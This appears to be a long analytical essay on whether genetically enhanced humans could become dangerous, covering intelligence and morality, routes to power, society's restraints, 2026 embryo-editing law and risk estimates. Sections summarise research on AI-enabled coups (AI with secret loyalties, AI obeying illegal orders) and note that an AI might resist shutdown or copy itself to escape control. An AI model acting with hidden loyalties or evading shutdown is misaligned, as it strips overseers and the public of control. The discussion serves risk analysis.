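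Evidence from politics similarly suggests that holding office changes what people do. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared winners of Indian elections with the runners-up, who had presumably wanted office just as much. The winners' declared wealth grew faster, by 3 to 5 percentage points a year. Some of that difference may have come from legitimate opportunities, and taking extra money is very different from mass murder. None of these studies shows whether more intelligent people resist the temptations of power better than others.

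### People whom the studies miss

The participants in Proto and colleagues' 2022 experiment had IQs between about 76 and 127. The Swedish military test had nine score levels, and violent crime fell with each step up, but the top level included everyone with an IQ above about 126. If IQ follows a normal distribution, only about 22 of the 700,514 men would have had IQs above 160, and the test could not distinguish them from others in the top level. Someone at +7 SD would be further above that level's cutoff than the cutoff is above the average.

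Studies of gifted people cover a slightly higher IQ range, but their findings disagree. From 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman followed about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs above 135, and reported very little crime among them. However, he found many of them through teachers' recommendations, which probably left out troublemakers. The criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, and they admitted to more offending than a comparison group with an average of about 115. But people who volunteer to describe their own crimes may be unusual. Given these sampling problems, neither study settles how very intelligent people behave. Enhanced people would also grow up under different pressures from gifted children today.

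Averages are also weak evidence about rare individuals, who matter most for the danger from a lone attacker. A sample of 10,313 people, like O'Boyle and colleagues', would on average include only one person from the most psychopathic 1 in 10,000. In the earlier worked example, the share of people who wanted mass death had to fall by about 98% to cancel out the effect of a 15-point gain for everyone. If Michels's correlation of −0.075 were entirely causal and held even for the most extreme people, the same gain would reduce the number of people as psychopathic as today's top 1 in 10,000 by about 26%. Under the same assumptions, Clearer Thinking's figure for sadism implies that the number of equally extreme sadists would fall by about 62%, which is still far short of 98%.

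### Side effects of genetic selection

Genetic enhancement of intelligence could change people's characters even if intelligence itself had no effect on character, because some genetic variants affect several traits and neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. Geneticists measure the overlap between two traits as a genetic correlation. Large genetic studies have found that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and a slightly higher risk of autism.

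A standard formula from animal breeding predicts how far selection for one trait moves another:

shift = *r* × *k* × *h*

Here *r* is the genetic correlation and *k* is the gain in the selected trait, measured in genetic standard deviations. *h* is the square root of the second trait's heritability, which is the share of differences between people in that trait that comes from genes. Suppose genes account for half of the differences in IQ and 40% of the differences in callousness. The genetic standard deviation of IQ is then about 10.6 points, so a gain of 50 points makes *k* about 4.7. A genetic correlation of 0.1 would make the average enhanced person 0.3 standard deviations more callous.

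| Genetic correlation between intelligence and callousness | Enhanced people as callous as today's top 1% | Enhanced people as callous as today's top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.06% | 0.02 in 10,000 |
| −0.1 | 0.4% | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 24 in 10,000 |

A correlation too weak to notice in daily life could therefore triple the number of extremely callous people or cut it by more than two thirds. The near-zero correlations in the meta-analyses don't rule this out. A good upbringing might raise intelligence and reduce callousness, which would hide the effect of genes that raise both. The formula is least reliable for very large changes, and it assumes that nobody selects for character at the same time.

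### A study that would help

Researchers could test for such side effects now by studying adult siblings. Chance determines which of their parents' variants each child inherits, so comparing siblings with high and low polygenic scores for intelligence resembles an experiment in embryo selection. If the siblings with higher scores were more callous on average, selecting embryos for intelligence would probably make people more callous too. With today's 12% scores and the assumptions behind the table, researchers would need about 13,000 pairs of siblings to have an 80% chance of detecting a genetic correlation of 0.1. They should ask friends and colleagues to rate each person's character rather than rely on self-reports.

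Swedish records could help researchers study people at the upper end of the intelligence scale. *Thinking positively* describes military test scores for 3 million men, including 370,000 pairs of brothers. About 4,000 of the men should have IQs above 145. Researchers could give the top scorers a harder test, compare them with their brothers, and look for fraud and abuse of office as well as violence. They could also invite some of the top scorers to play games like Bendahan's, with and without the chance to act unobserved. If the most intelligent men behaved well only when others could see them, their clean criminal records would be much less reassuring.

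## Whether greater intelligence gives power over others

Whether enhanced people could dominate society depends on how much their intelligence would help them gain money, office and followers. Without any of these, even a brilliant and callous person could not rule anyone. Records of politicians, executives and high earners suggest that intelligence helps, but less than one might expect, and that most of the cleverest people never hold much power.

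### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same Swedish military tests as Frisell and colleagues' study of crime to compare the teenage scores of men who later entered politics with everyone else's. It covered men born from 1951 to 1980. On the IQ scale, unsuccessful candidates for local councils averaged about 104, elected councillors 107, mayors 110 and members of parliament (MPs) 113. The gap between politicians and their own siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family background explains only a minor part of their advantage.

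In 2011, Swedish doctors averaged about 8 IQ points more than MPs, and economists and political scientists also outscored the MPs. The MPs did better than the academics on a separate leadership score, which psychologists had given them as recruits after interviews to judge qualities such as initiative and emotional stability.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same kind of records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The median head of a large company, with assets above about $1.3 billion, had higher cognitive ability than 83% of men, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He scored higher than 92% in the psychologists' ratings, which had nearly twice as much weight as cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive. Height also predicted who did, with each centimetre equivalent to about 0.9 IQ points. At that rate,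 a gain of 50 IQ points would be equivalent to 55 extra centimetres, which mainly shows how far strong enhancement lies outside the data.

More than 60,000 of the men had a better combination of these traits than the median head of a large company. Many may not have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that the pressure and uncertainty put off a large share of the most intelligent people. But about 18,000 of the men with better traits had gone into management, so lack of interest is only part of the explanation.

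American executives may be more exceptional. Jonathan Wai estimated in 2013 that 38.6% of Fortune 500 CEOs had attended universities whose entry scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. Attendance measures ability less directly than a test score does, since family money and connections also help people get into such universities.

### Top earners

People can use money to gain influence without being elected. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on the military test they took at 18 or 19 with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at roughly 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. In a statement from the University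 of Amsterdam (2023), one of the researchers attributed very high pay largely to luck and social background.

Finnish records show no such levelling-off. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note, uses military tests and earnings at the same ages, with full records for 336,000 men. The average rank on the cognitive test was about 60 out of 100 for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, 68 for those at the 90th, and 80 for those in the top 1%. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed. One possibility is that the richest people report income as wages in one country and as capital gains in the other.

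The disagreement matters less for enhancement than it might seem, because in both countries the typical man in the top 1% of earners was clever but not remarkably so, and many men with higher scores earned far less.

### Leading people who are less intelligent

A very intelligent person may also find it hard to win followers. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders need people who understand them and few people who can outthink them. In his model, people understand a leader who is up to 1 standard deviation more intelligent than they are. If *z* is the leader's distance above the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that level, the leader's potential influence is

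[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but still understand, and the second is the share who are more intelligent than the leader:

| Leader's distance above the group's average | Less intelligent but able to understand | More intelligent than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| +1 SD | 34% | 16% | 18% |
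| +1.2 SD | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| +2 SD | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| +3 SD | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Leaders have the most influence over a group when their intelligence is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. At 7 standard deviations above the average, only about one person in a billion would understand the leader.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the model on 171 middle managers at multinational companies, using their IQ scores and anonymous ratings from about eight colleagues of each. Ratings of good leadership rose with IQ up to about 120, close to the 124 the model predicted for these groups, and were clearly falling by 128.

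Ratings measure how leaders seem to others, which may differ from what they achieve. Antonakis and his co-authors note that historians tend to rate more intelligent American presidents as better at the job (a correlation of 0.55), although the most intelligent won their elections by the narrowest margins. The model also depends on the assumption that leaders can't simplify what they say without seeming condescending or unsophisticated. A gifted manipulator might manage to do this, or might hire a popular spokesman.

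Enhanced leaders could also choose enhanced followers. According to the model, the ideal leader of a group with an average IQ of 150 would have an IQ of about 168. Such a leader could reach ordinary people through intermediaries. If each level of an organisation were 18 points above the one below, a leader at 172 would need only three levels of managers, at 154, 136 and 118, to direct workers with an average IQ of 100.

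### Beyond the tested range

None of this research shows what a person at +7 SD could do. The top band of the Swedish test starts at an IQ of about 126, and the highest score among the managers Antonakis studied was equivalent to about 146. The Swedish and Finnish test records also cover only men.

The Swedish MPs' scores allow a rough extrapolation to higher intelligence. If they follow a bell curve as wide as the whole population's, a man at +3 SD is about 9 times as likely as the average adult to be an MP, and someone at +7 SD would be about 250 times as likely. Parliament has 349 seats for about 7 million adults, so the person at +7 SD would have only about a 1 in 80 chance of being an MP at any given time. A thousand such people would hold 12 or 13 seats. The real figure would be lower if voters dislike leaders they can't understand, and higher if such people had political skills that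 nobody has yet seen.

These records also measure success within existing institutions, but an exceptional scientist could instead gain power by inventing something. Intelligence seems to help more with invention. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest spatial reasoning scores became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. An inventor would still need money, workers and usually a government's permission to turn a discovery into control over other people.

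### The first generation as a group

Enhanced people might be more powerful together than their individual careers would suggest, and tsvibt has warned that a minority with sole access to the technology could escape society's control. How much the first generation stood out would depend on how intelligent its members would have been without enhancement. The table imagines 100,000 enhanced people, half of whom score above their group's average:

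| Average IQ of the enhanced group | Other people alive above that level | Enhanced share of everyone above it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.4 million | 1.4% |
| 160 | 250,000 | 17% |
| 175 | 2,300 | 96% |
| 190 | 8 | more than 99.9% |

The danger of a ruling group is greater if the first customers are already exceptionally intelligent. The first row corresponds to a 50-point gain for the children of average couples. These people would be a small minority even among the very intelligent, and many others could check their reasoning or compete for the same jobs. The third row corresponds to the same gain for children who would otherwise have had IQs of 125, and nearly everyone at the resulting level would be enhanced.

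Members of this generation would be close in age and might have attended the same few schools and known one another since childhood. They might also cooperate well, as the high scorers did in Proto and colleagues' experiments. But being similarly able would not give them the same aims. Sweden's politicians are more able than average, yet they compete in rival parties, and ambitious enhanced people might see one another as their main rivals. Hostility from everyone else could do more to unite them than their intelligence would.

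Enhanced people would also need time to reach senior positions. The average Swedish mayor is 52 and the average MP about 50, ages that people conceived in 2030 would reach around 2080. Some would advance faster, especially in business, but unenhanced people would hold most senior positions for decades and could see the enhanced group gaining influence.

### Inherited advantage and state programmes

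Families could preserve an early lead across generations. A child gets half of each parent's DNA, so if an enhanced person with a purely genetic gain of 50 points had children with an unenhanced partner, the children would keep about 25 points on average. The grandchildren would keep about 12 and the great-grandchildren about 6, if each generation also chose unenhanced partners. If enhanced people married only one another, the whole gain would pass down. Marriage patterns could therefore determine whether a separate class formed, even if nobody planned one.

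At present, wealth and ability often do not go together. Adams and colleagues found that founders and heirs who ran family companies scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the heads of non-family companies. Ownership can keep a family in charge without exceptional talent. But less able heirs may lose the company to better competitors, and enhancement could remove that weakness.

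In Sweden, the fathers of mayors had earned about as much as other men of their generation, and the fathers of MPs only moderately more. Dal Bó and colleagues call this an "inclusive meritocracy", in which parties can recruit able people from every social class because every class has them. Society might lose this inclusiveness if only the rich could buy their children 50 extra IQ points, because even fair selection by ability would then fill parliament with the children of the rich.

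A government could deliberately produce an enhanced group, and it would already have an army, schools and a police force through which to use it. *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* compares gene editing with nuclear weapons and recalls the argument that, because progress was unstoppable, American dominance was the safest outcome. Several countries could reason the same way about enhancement. The comparison also suggests that more countries could pursue enhancement than nuclear weapons, which are so hard to produce that only a few states have them.

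A state enhancement programme would be a slow and uncertain way to gain power. A government that enhanced 1,000 children a year would wait two decades for the first group to grow up, and rival governments might discover the programme and start their own. A dictator would also have to trust the enhanced adults with important work. They might use their abilities to replace him, so he would have reason to keep them in laboratories and away from the army.

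### Whether access would widen, and whether that would help

tsvibt's remedy is wide access, which would empower the law-abiding majority too. Some supporters concede that genetic enhancement would almost certainly increase inequality at first, but expect most people to get it eventually. Embryo editing needs only tiny amounts of chemicals, so a procedure could become cheap once someone had paid for the research.

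Universal access would be expensive until then. At the $100,000 per genome that tsvibt estimated for repeated embryo selection, enhancing all of the roughly 130 million children born each year would cost $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's economic output. Many parents would refuse on religious or moral grounds, or conceive without a clinic. More than 40 countries formally prohibit germline modification, according to Darnovsky and Hosman, so for some time access could depend on who can afford to travel.

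Genetic enhancement differs from most technologies that begin as luxuries because people who miss it at conception cannot get it later, whereas someone who buys a mobile phone late soon catches up with earlier buyers. Even if every child had access from 2050, unenhanced adults would be a large part of the population until the end of the century.

The same fact limits the first generation's advantage. Its members could not easily upgrade either, so children from poorer families who received a better version ten years later might surpass them. The first generation would then have to rely on the wealth and positions it had already gained. Its lead would last longest if it could use those positions to keep the improved version from others.

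If everyone gained 50 IQ points, nobody's rank in intelligence would change, and elections and promotions depend heavily on rank. Universal enhancement would therefore do much more to prevent a new ruling group from forming than to weaken the existing one.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

Even the most capable ruler has to persuade or frighten people into cooperating. In 1920 right-wing officers seized Berlin, but their coup collapsed within days because officials would not carry out their orders and workers went on strike. In 1991 Soviet hardliners arrested President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup failed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Greater intelligence might have helped the plotters choose a better moment, but they would still have needed soldiers, officials and workers to govern.

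AI could remove this dependence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses top experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. They identify three sources of danger:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A human soldier may refuse an illegal order, but the AI would obey.
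- Someone involved in developing an AI could give it a secret loyalty. Governments and armies might then adopt the system without knowing whom it really served.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else, and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons that others could not match.

According to a forum summary of *AI-enabled coups*, heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and one could happen even in an established democracy. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three ways such a coup could happen. Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the institutions that limit his power.

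The more human helpers a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), a plot of 10 people has about a 90% chance of staying secret. With 100 people the chance is about 37%, and with 1,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000. For a plot of 1,000 to be as safe as a plot of 10, each member would have to be about 100 times less likely to talk. An enhanced leader might choose more reliable people, but an improvement that large seems unlikely. Someone with thousands of obedient AI systems could do the same work while trusting only a few people.

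An enhanced group could not replace everyone else with its own members. The American armed forces alone have about 1.3 million people on active duty, 13 times as many as the hypothetical first generation of 100,000. The enhanced group would also have to grow food, maintain power stations and police cities. An IQ of 175 would not let one person do the physical work of many, whereas a ruler with advanced AI could expand the workforce by making more robots and running more copies of the software.

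### Enhanced people who control AI

Enhancement would help most before a takeover, while someone is getting into a position to attempt one. An exceptionally intelligent person would be more likely to lead an AI company or to have the technical skill to insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. A group of such people might also notice opportunities that others missed. But people without enhancement already run leading AI companies and powerful governments, so enhancement isn't necessary for reaching such a position.

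Enhancement might also help plotters keep control of their own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who try to seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over instead, because they would have to trust the system to seize power and could not easily have other people supervise it. Enhanced plotters might be better at recognising deception. If so, enhancement would make an AI takeover less likely but a successful human coup more likely. The benefit would shrink as the AI became more capable, because a gain of 50 IQ points might not be enough to understand an ASI's plans.

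After a takeover, a ruler with obedient AI would hardly need cognitive enhancement. A ruler with an IQ of 110 could order the AI to find weaknesses in a proposed law or identify likely rebels, and would get nearly the same answers as a ruler with an IQ of 180.

Enhanced children would take so long to grow up that people may well seize power with AI first. They could then use AI to develop enhancement for their own children and deny it to everyone else. The enhanced ruling class would then be a result of the takeover, not its cause, and the rest of the population would have lost the power to refuse to work or fight before the first enhanced child was born.

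## Whether society could control much more capable people

Until AI can replace soldiers and workers, even a brilliant ruler needs other people's cooperation. That need is one of several restraints on everyone today. The danger from enhanced people depends on how many of these restraints would still work on them.

Losing control of an AI usually means that its developers can no longer correct it or switch it off. Nobody has that kind of control over an adult human. Society has a looser control over its members. It can usually stop them from doing serious harm, punish them if they do it, and remove them from office. It would lose control of enhanced people if nobody else could stop them from killing, stealing or staying in power. An enhanced president who won a fair election and left office after losing the next one would still be under society's control.

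### The restraints on people today

| Restraint | Strongly enhanced person | ASI |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence in childhood | Still lasts many years, but the child may learn to deceive adults earlier | Training may take only months |
| Need for others' labour | Remains until machines can do the work | Ends once machines can run factories and power stations |
| Law | Weaker, because the person may be harder to catch | Courts can punish its owners, but perhaps not the system |
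| Reputation | Remains, but the person may be better at faking a good one | Copies could act under many names |
| Physical vulnerability | Unchanged | Computers are vulnerable, but copies may run in many places |
| Ageing and death | Unchanged, unless people are also enhanced to live longer | None |

Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age. By that definition, a six-year-old with an IQ of 150 reasons about as well as an average nine-year-old. Parents can usually see through a nine-year-old's lies, so they would have years to notice cruelty and respond to it. A child with an IQ of 200 would reason like an average sixteen-year-old by age eight, leaving parents much less time.

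Intelligence probably makes criminals harder to catch, but the police get another chance each time someone breaks the law. If an enhanced fraudster committed 50 crimes and the police had only a 5% chance of solving each one, he would have about an 8% chance of getting away with all of them. The law is much less useful against someone who plans a single catastrophic crime. A person who wanted to release a deadly pathogen would need to avoid attention only until the release, and punishing them afterwards would not save the victims.

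Death has often limited the harm that tyrants do. The Soviet leadership released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death in 1953. Higher intelligence would not by itself lengthen anyone's life, but parents who could choose their children's genes would probably choose long life as well. A ruler who took power at 40 and lived to 120 instead of 85 would have 35 more years to make the regime permanent.

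Developers own their AI systems, so they are allowed to inspect, retrain or shut them down, which no government may do to a citizen. But a capable system might resist, or copy itself before it is shut down. Arresting a single murderer can end the threat from that person, whereas shutting down one copy of an AI does not stop copies running elsewhere. Developers therefore have most of their control over an AI before it escapes. Society has less control over how a child turns out than developers have over an AI they are training, but it has a better chance of stopping a dangerous adult than an escaped AI.

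### Institutions designed for ordinary people

tsvibt's worry about bringing up very unusual children also applies to regulating them as adults. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that society would be worse at persuading them, understanding what they were doing and punishing them. An ethics committee might approve a dangerous experiment, for example, because none of its members could follow the proposal. The essay adds that political conflict over enhancement could distract governments from other dangers. People without enhancement might also come to feel that they had no say in the future and stop trying to influence it.

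Governments could hire enhanced regulators, which would help eventually. But the first enhanced regulators would finish their education at the same time as the first enhanced scientists, and would work under unenhanced managers for decades. If the first generation formed a close community, some regulators would also be checking their friends' work.

Regulators don't always need to be as clever as the people they regulate. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has without being better physicists than its weapons designers. Requiring laboratories to check who is ordering dangerous DNA would hinder a brilliant terrorist as well as an ordinary one. This approach works for projects that need rare materials or large buildings, but it would do little to stop someone from developing a dangerous theory or deceiving voters.

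### What rights rule out

AI companies test their systems by putting them in invented situations where they could cheat or cause harm. Nobody could ethically do this repeatedly to an enhanced child, or keep the child in isolation until the results were reassuring. Governments that respect human rights also cannot lock people up solely because their intelligence could make them dangerous. They do detain some people who have committed no crime, such as severely mentally ill people who threaten others, but they need evidence about the individual. Forcibly altering an enhanced adult's brain would be an even more serious violation, and the person would have had no say in being enhanced.

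Even a public register of enhanced people would be hard to justify. It might help others notice if a small group was gaining too much influence, but it would also help persecutors find targets. A commenter on tsvibt's essay *The principle of genomic liberty* wanted a right to keep the details of one's chosen genes confidential.

Most safeguards therefore have to restrict what parents and clinics may do before birth, or adults' access to dangerous jobs and materials. Nobody has a right to run a weapons laboratory, so a government can reject candidates it doesn't trust. Althaus and Baumann want cheat-proof tests for dark traits, perhaps based on brain scans, and compare them to security clearances, for which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. No such test exists, and studies of prisoners would be a poor basis for one.

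Even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 1% of candidates are malevolent, and that the test detects 90% of them and clears 95% of everyone else. Among 1,000 candidates, 9 of the 10 malevolent ones would fail, but so would about 50 others. An employer with plenty of applicants might accept that many errors, but failing the test would not justify imprisoning anyone. A government could also misuse the test to disqualify its opponents.

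### Selecting embryos for character

Choosing the embryo with the lowest score for dark traits in each family would reduce those traits more than rejecting only the embryos with the worst scores. If a polygenic score explained 5% of the differences in callousness, choosing the lowest-scoring of 10 embryos would make the average child about a quarter of a standard deviation less callous, by the same arithmetic as for IQ. That small shift would cut the share of children as callous as today's top 1 in 10,000 by about 63%. A shift of one standard deviation would cut it by almost 99%.

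Parents who gave equal weight to reducing callousness and raising IQ would get about 70% of the possible improvement in each, if the two traits were unrelated. Some would prefer the full gain in IQ.

A score for callousness would also be harder to develop than one for intelligence, because the most manipulative participants might lie on the questionnaires. Some of the variants geneticists found might then affect people's willingness to admit their faults rather than their callousness.

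The dark traits seem to share some genetic causes, so selecting against one would probably reduce the others. Althaus and Baumann consider this overlap mostly helpful, but the overlap would make it hard to remove sadism without also removing some useful ambition. They warn that shifting a personality trait by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. The danger that a regime would select against disobedience would be greatest if selection were compulsory.

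### Genomic liberty and its exceptions

tsvibt would leave most of these decisions to parents. His principle of "genomic liberty" is that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, which the law should protect much as it protects free speech. The right would cover attempts to raise a child's intelligence. But it would have exceptions, and governments could ban choices that:

- are clearly very unsafe, such as traits far outside the human range
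- remove a core part of human nature, such as guilt, empathy or dependence on other people
- are likely to do extreme harm to others
- leave the child unable to communicate, for example by making them so obedient that they could not complain

The right belongs only to parents, so international bodies could still stop a government from breeding "supersoldiers".

The exception for harm to others would allow few bans. *The principle of genomic liberty* gives an example of what governments could forbid: a child who is more disagreeable than all but 1 in a billion people and less conscientious than all but 1 in 600. But the essay holds that parents should be free to have a child who is among the most disagreeable 1 in 40 and the least conscientious 1 in 6. On a bell curve, these levels of disagreeableness are about 6 and 2 standard deviations above average. The essay doesn't specify where between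 them the law should draw the line, and a brilliant person who is 4 standard deviations more disagreeable than average could be very dangerous.

People also disagree about which parts of human nature matter. One commenter thought it could be worthwhile to remove soldiers' fear, or to remove the need for other people in astronauts on long missions. tsvibt found such examples alarming. A person who didn't need anyone else would lack one of the main restraints on human behaviour.

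The principle relies on children growing up and telling society whether their parents chose well. Their reports would help reveal genetic choices that made children miserable, but not those that made them dangerous to others, because a dangerous person who was content would have no reason to complain.

### Open access and limits on enhancement

tsvibt also supports open access. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that restricting enhancement would be impractical as well as unfair, since parents already use the same kind of technology to screen embryos for disease. But malicious people would have access too, and access would probably remain unequal for decades.

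Governments could also make tsvibt's target of +7 SD a legal limit on enhancement. But regulators can't measure an embryo's IQ, so they would have to limit its polygenic score. In tsvibt's calculation for repeated selection, an embryo whose score is 10 standard deviations above average has an expected IQ of 150. About 1 in 26 people with that score would exceed 175, because the score only partly predicts intelligence. If better research doubled the correlation between score and IQ, the same score would mean an expected IQ of 200. Regulators would have to lower the limit whenever the scores became better predictors, while ambitious parents and governments pressed them to raise it.

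### The law in 2026

The alternative is to ban the technology altogether. Many countries already prohibit germline editing, and in July 2026 Japan passed a law against implanting edited embryos. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* lists maximum penalties of 10 years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen. The earlier guidelines had no penalties, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. The new law also covers embryos made from lab-grown eggs and sperm, so it would probably prevent repeated embryo selection. It still allows basic research.

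The United States relies on a clause of about 100 words that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos (Undark, *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). Congress has added the clause to spending bills every year for about a decade, and it would lapse without renewal. According to NPR (2025), some observers thought the Trump administration might lift the restriction because it favours deregulation and fertility treatment. Creating an edited baby was still illegal in September 2026, when *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) described Origin Genomics' efforts to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

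Cathy Tie, who runs the company, hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal restriction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. This may not work, because legislators wrote those laws mainly for patients who are already seriously ill.

South Africa has not decided whether to allow heritable genome editing. Its health research ethics council withdrew a section on the practice from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation on the question, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

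The law is more permissive about embryo selection than about editing. No American federal law forbids selecting embryos for intelligence. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions, but some patients have obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight in the United States for IQ predictions. A country that forbids editing may therefore still allow small gains through selection.

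### Moratoria and bans

In 2019, a few months after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a temporary global moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. In May 2025 three professional organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Undark reports that they estimated researchers would need much more than a decade to understand the risks. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

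These proposals would give governments time, but a moratorium that ended once editing was medically safe would not prevent the dangers discussed here, because an edited child could be healthy and still be dangerous to other people.

Permanently banning enhancement while allowing treatment would require a clear line between the two. The National Academies' *Enhancement* shows how hard that line is to draw, using the example of gene editing to lower cholesterol. The edit would be treatment for a patient with severe heart disease, prevention for a sibling with high cholesterol, and close to enhancement for the patient's healthy 21-year-old child. Similarly, if a couple wanted to raise their child's expected IQ from 85 to 95, that would be an enhancement by most definitions, but it would bring the child closer to the average and pose no obvious threat to anyone.

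Companies may also move to countries with weaker laws. Undark reports that Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Max Berry, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, said at a 2025 meeting that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A government could punish a clinic or the returning parents, but it could hardly punish the child.

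Regulators also face what philosophers of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to regulate before anyone knows what it will do, and by the time its effects are clear, it may be too widespread to control. The dilemma is especially severe for embryo enhancement, because the children take so long to grow up. If clinics enhanced 1,000 children in the first year and 50% more each year after that, about 6.6 million would be born before the first turned 20. A ban at that point could stop clinics from enhancing more children, but the 6.6 million already born would have the same rights as everyone else.

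## Which risk assessments include enhancement, and what numbers can be put on it

There seems to be no published estimate of how likely human enhancement is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have estimated the risk from AI many times since 2008, but their surveys of catastrophic risk mostly leave enhancement out or treat it as a remedy.

### Enhancement in surveys of catastrophic risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early survey, gave enhancement an unusually prominent place. It sorted existential disasters into four groups and roughly ranked the scenarios in each by probability. In one group, "shrieks", highly enhanced beings arise, but the future they create is only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. Bostrom put "take-over by a transcending upload" first in this group, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. An upload is an emulation of a particular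 person's brain. In this scenario, one upload repeatedly makes itself smarter until everyone else is far behind, and prevents anyone from following. The future may then reflect one person's selfish preferences.

The same paper also recommends enhancing intelligence, because more intelligent people could better handle many risks. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that enhancement could make evil people "better at pursuing their wicked ambitions", but thought it worth promoting on balance. He also considered it an existential disaster if humanity never became a society of highly enhanced people. By that definition, a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement could be a catastrophe, though this will not persuade anyone who sees no great loss in people staying as they are.

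By 2014 Bostrom was treating the threat as indirect, and in *Superintelligence as existential risk*, a map of his book's arguments, enhancement endangers humanity only by leading to superintelligence. Other writers have stressed the benefits. *The Case for Radically Enhancing Humanity* calls cognitive and moral enhancement speculative but reports that both were gaining support among researchers as ways to create "a less doomsday-prone population".

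The nearest thing to a published number for enhancement risk covers enhanced animals together with unrelated risks. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote a report for the Global Challenges Foundation with a chapter on unknown consequences. Vice lists some of its examples, including hostile aliens, a video game so addictive that people die rather than stop playing, and experiments that make animals more intelligent than humans. According to Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, Pamlin and Armstrong gave all such risks together a 0.5% chance of killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation within 100 years. Aird's database has no category for human enhancement.

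*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) traces the danger to humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, which is close to Persson and Savulescu's worry, but it gives no separate estimate for enhancement. Ord's figures for existential catastrophe by 2120, as Aird lists them, include 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics, 0.1% for nuclear war, 2% for other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology, and 3% for unforeseen ones. If he had included a direct takeover by enhanced people, it would presumably have been part of the 2%.

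More recent work is similar. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses dark traits in powerful people without mentioning enhancement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* opens with a list of challenges that includes a human takeover, but by whoever controls superintelligence rather than by enhanced people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the evidence on asteroids, volcanoes, climate change, disease, nuclear war and AI, but does not discuss enhancement separately.

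Most of these writers classify a disaster by what directly causes the deaths, so leaving out enhancement doesn't show that they thought it was safe. They would count the deaths under engineered pandemics if an enhanced terrorist released a pathogen, and under AI if enhanced researchers hastened a fatal ASI.

### Published probabilities for AI

The estimates for AI vary enormously. This selection comes from Aird's database:

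| Estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a conference on catastrophic risk, 2008 | Superintelligent AI causes extinction by 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% |
| Survey of AI experts, 2016 | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI is ever built | 18% (mean) |
| Survey of AI experts, 2017 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
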